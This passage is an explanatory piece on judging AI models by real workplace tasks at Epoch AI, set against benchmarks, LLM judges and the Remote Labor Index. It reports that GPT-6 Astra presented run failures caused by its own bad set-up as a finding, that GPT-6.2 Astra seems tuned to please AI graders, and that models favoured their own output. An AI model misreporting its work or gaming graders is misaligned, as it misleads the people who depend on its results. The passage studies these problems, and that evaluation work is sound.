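People who do a job can judge more than how an answer reads. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as analysing data, designing graphics and planning research (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). They assessed the work by the standards they apply to employees, using a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task to the model.

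The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and a person would still have to find and fix every remaining mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who runs such experiments would look for a fault in the set-up, but a reader of the write-up could easily have believed the finding.

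The next versions of both models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. But on the hand-graded work tasks in Hong's (2026) *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees.

In the SOS-Bench and GSM8K comparisons, answer keys revealed weaknesses that an LLM judge had overlooked. At Epoch, human graders found a difference that the benchmarks had not shown, probably because benchmark questions usually specify the task, while much of Epoch's work consists of deciding what matters. The blogger Zvi, drawing on users' reactions, similarly writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out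 what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. An LLM judge might not have been a good substitute for Epoch's staff, because Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

The 17-point gap depends on one employer's tasks and preferences, and a company with different work might rank the two models differently. Both models also come from large commercial pipelines, so the gap is evidence about how models are judged, not about light tuning.

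The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, video, audio and web apps. Human evaluators compare a model's version of a freelance project with the one a paid professional delivered. The main score is a win-or-tie rate, the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best model scored 2.5% when the index first appeared.
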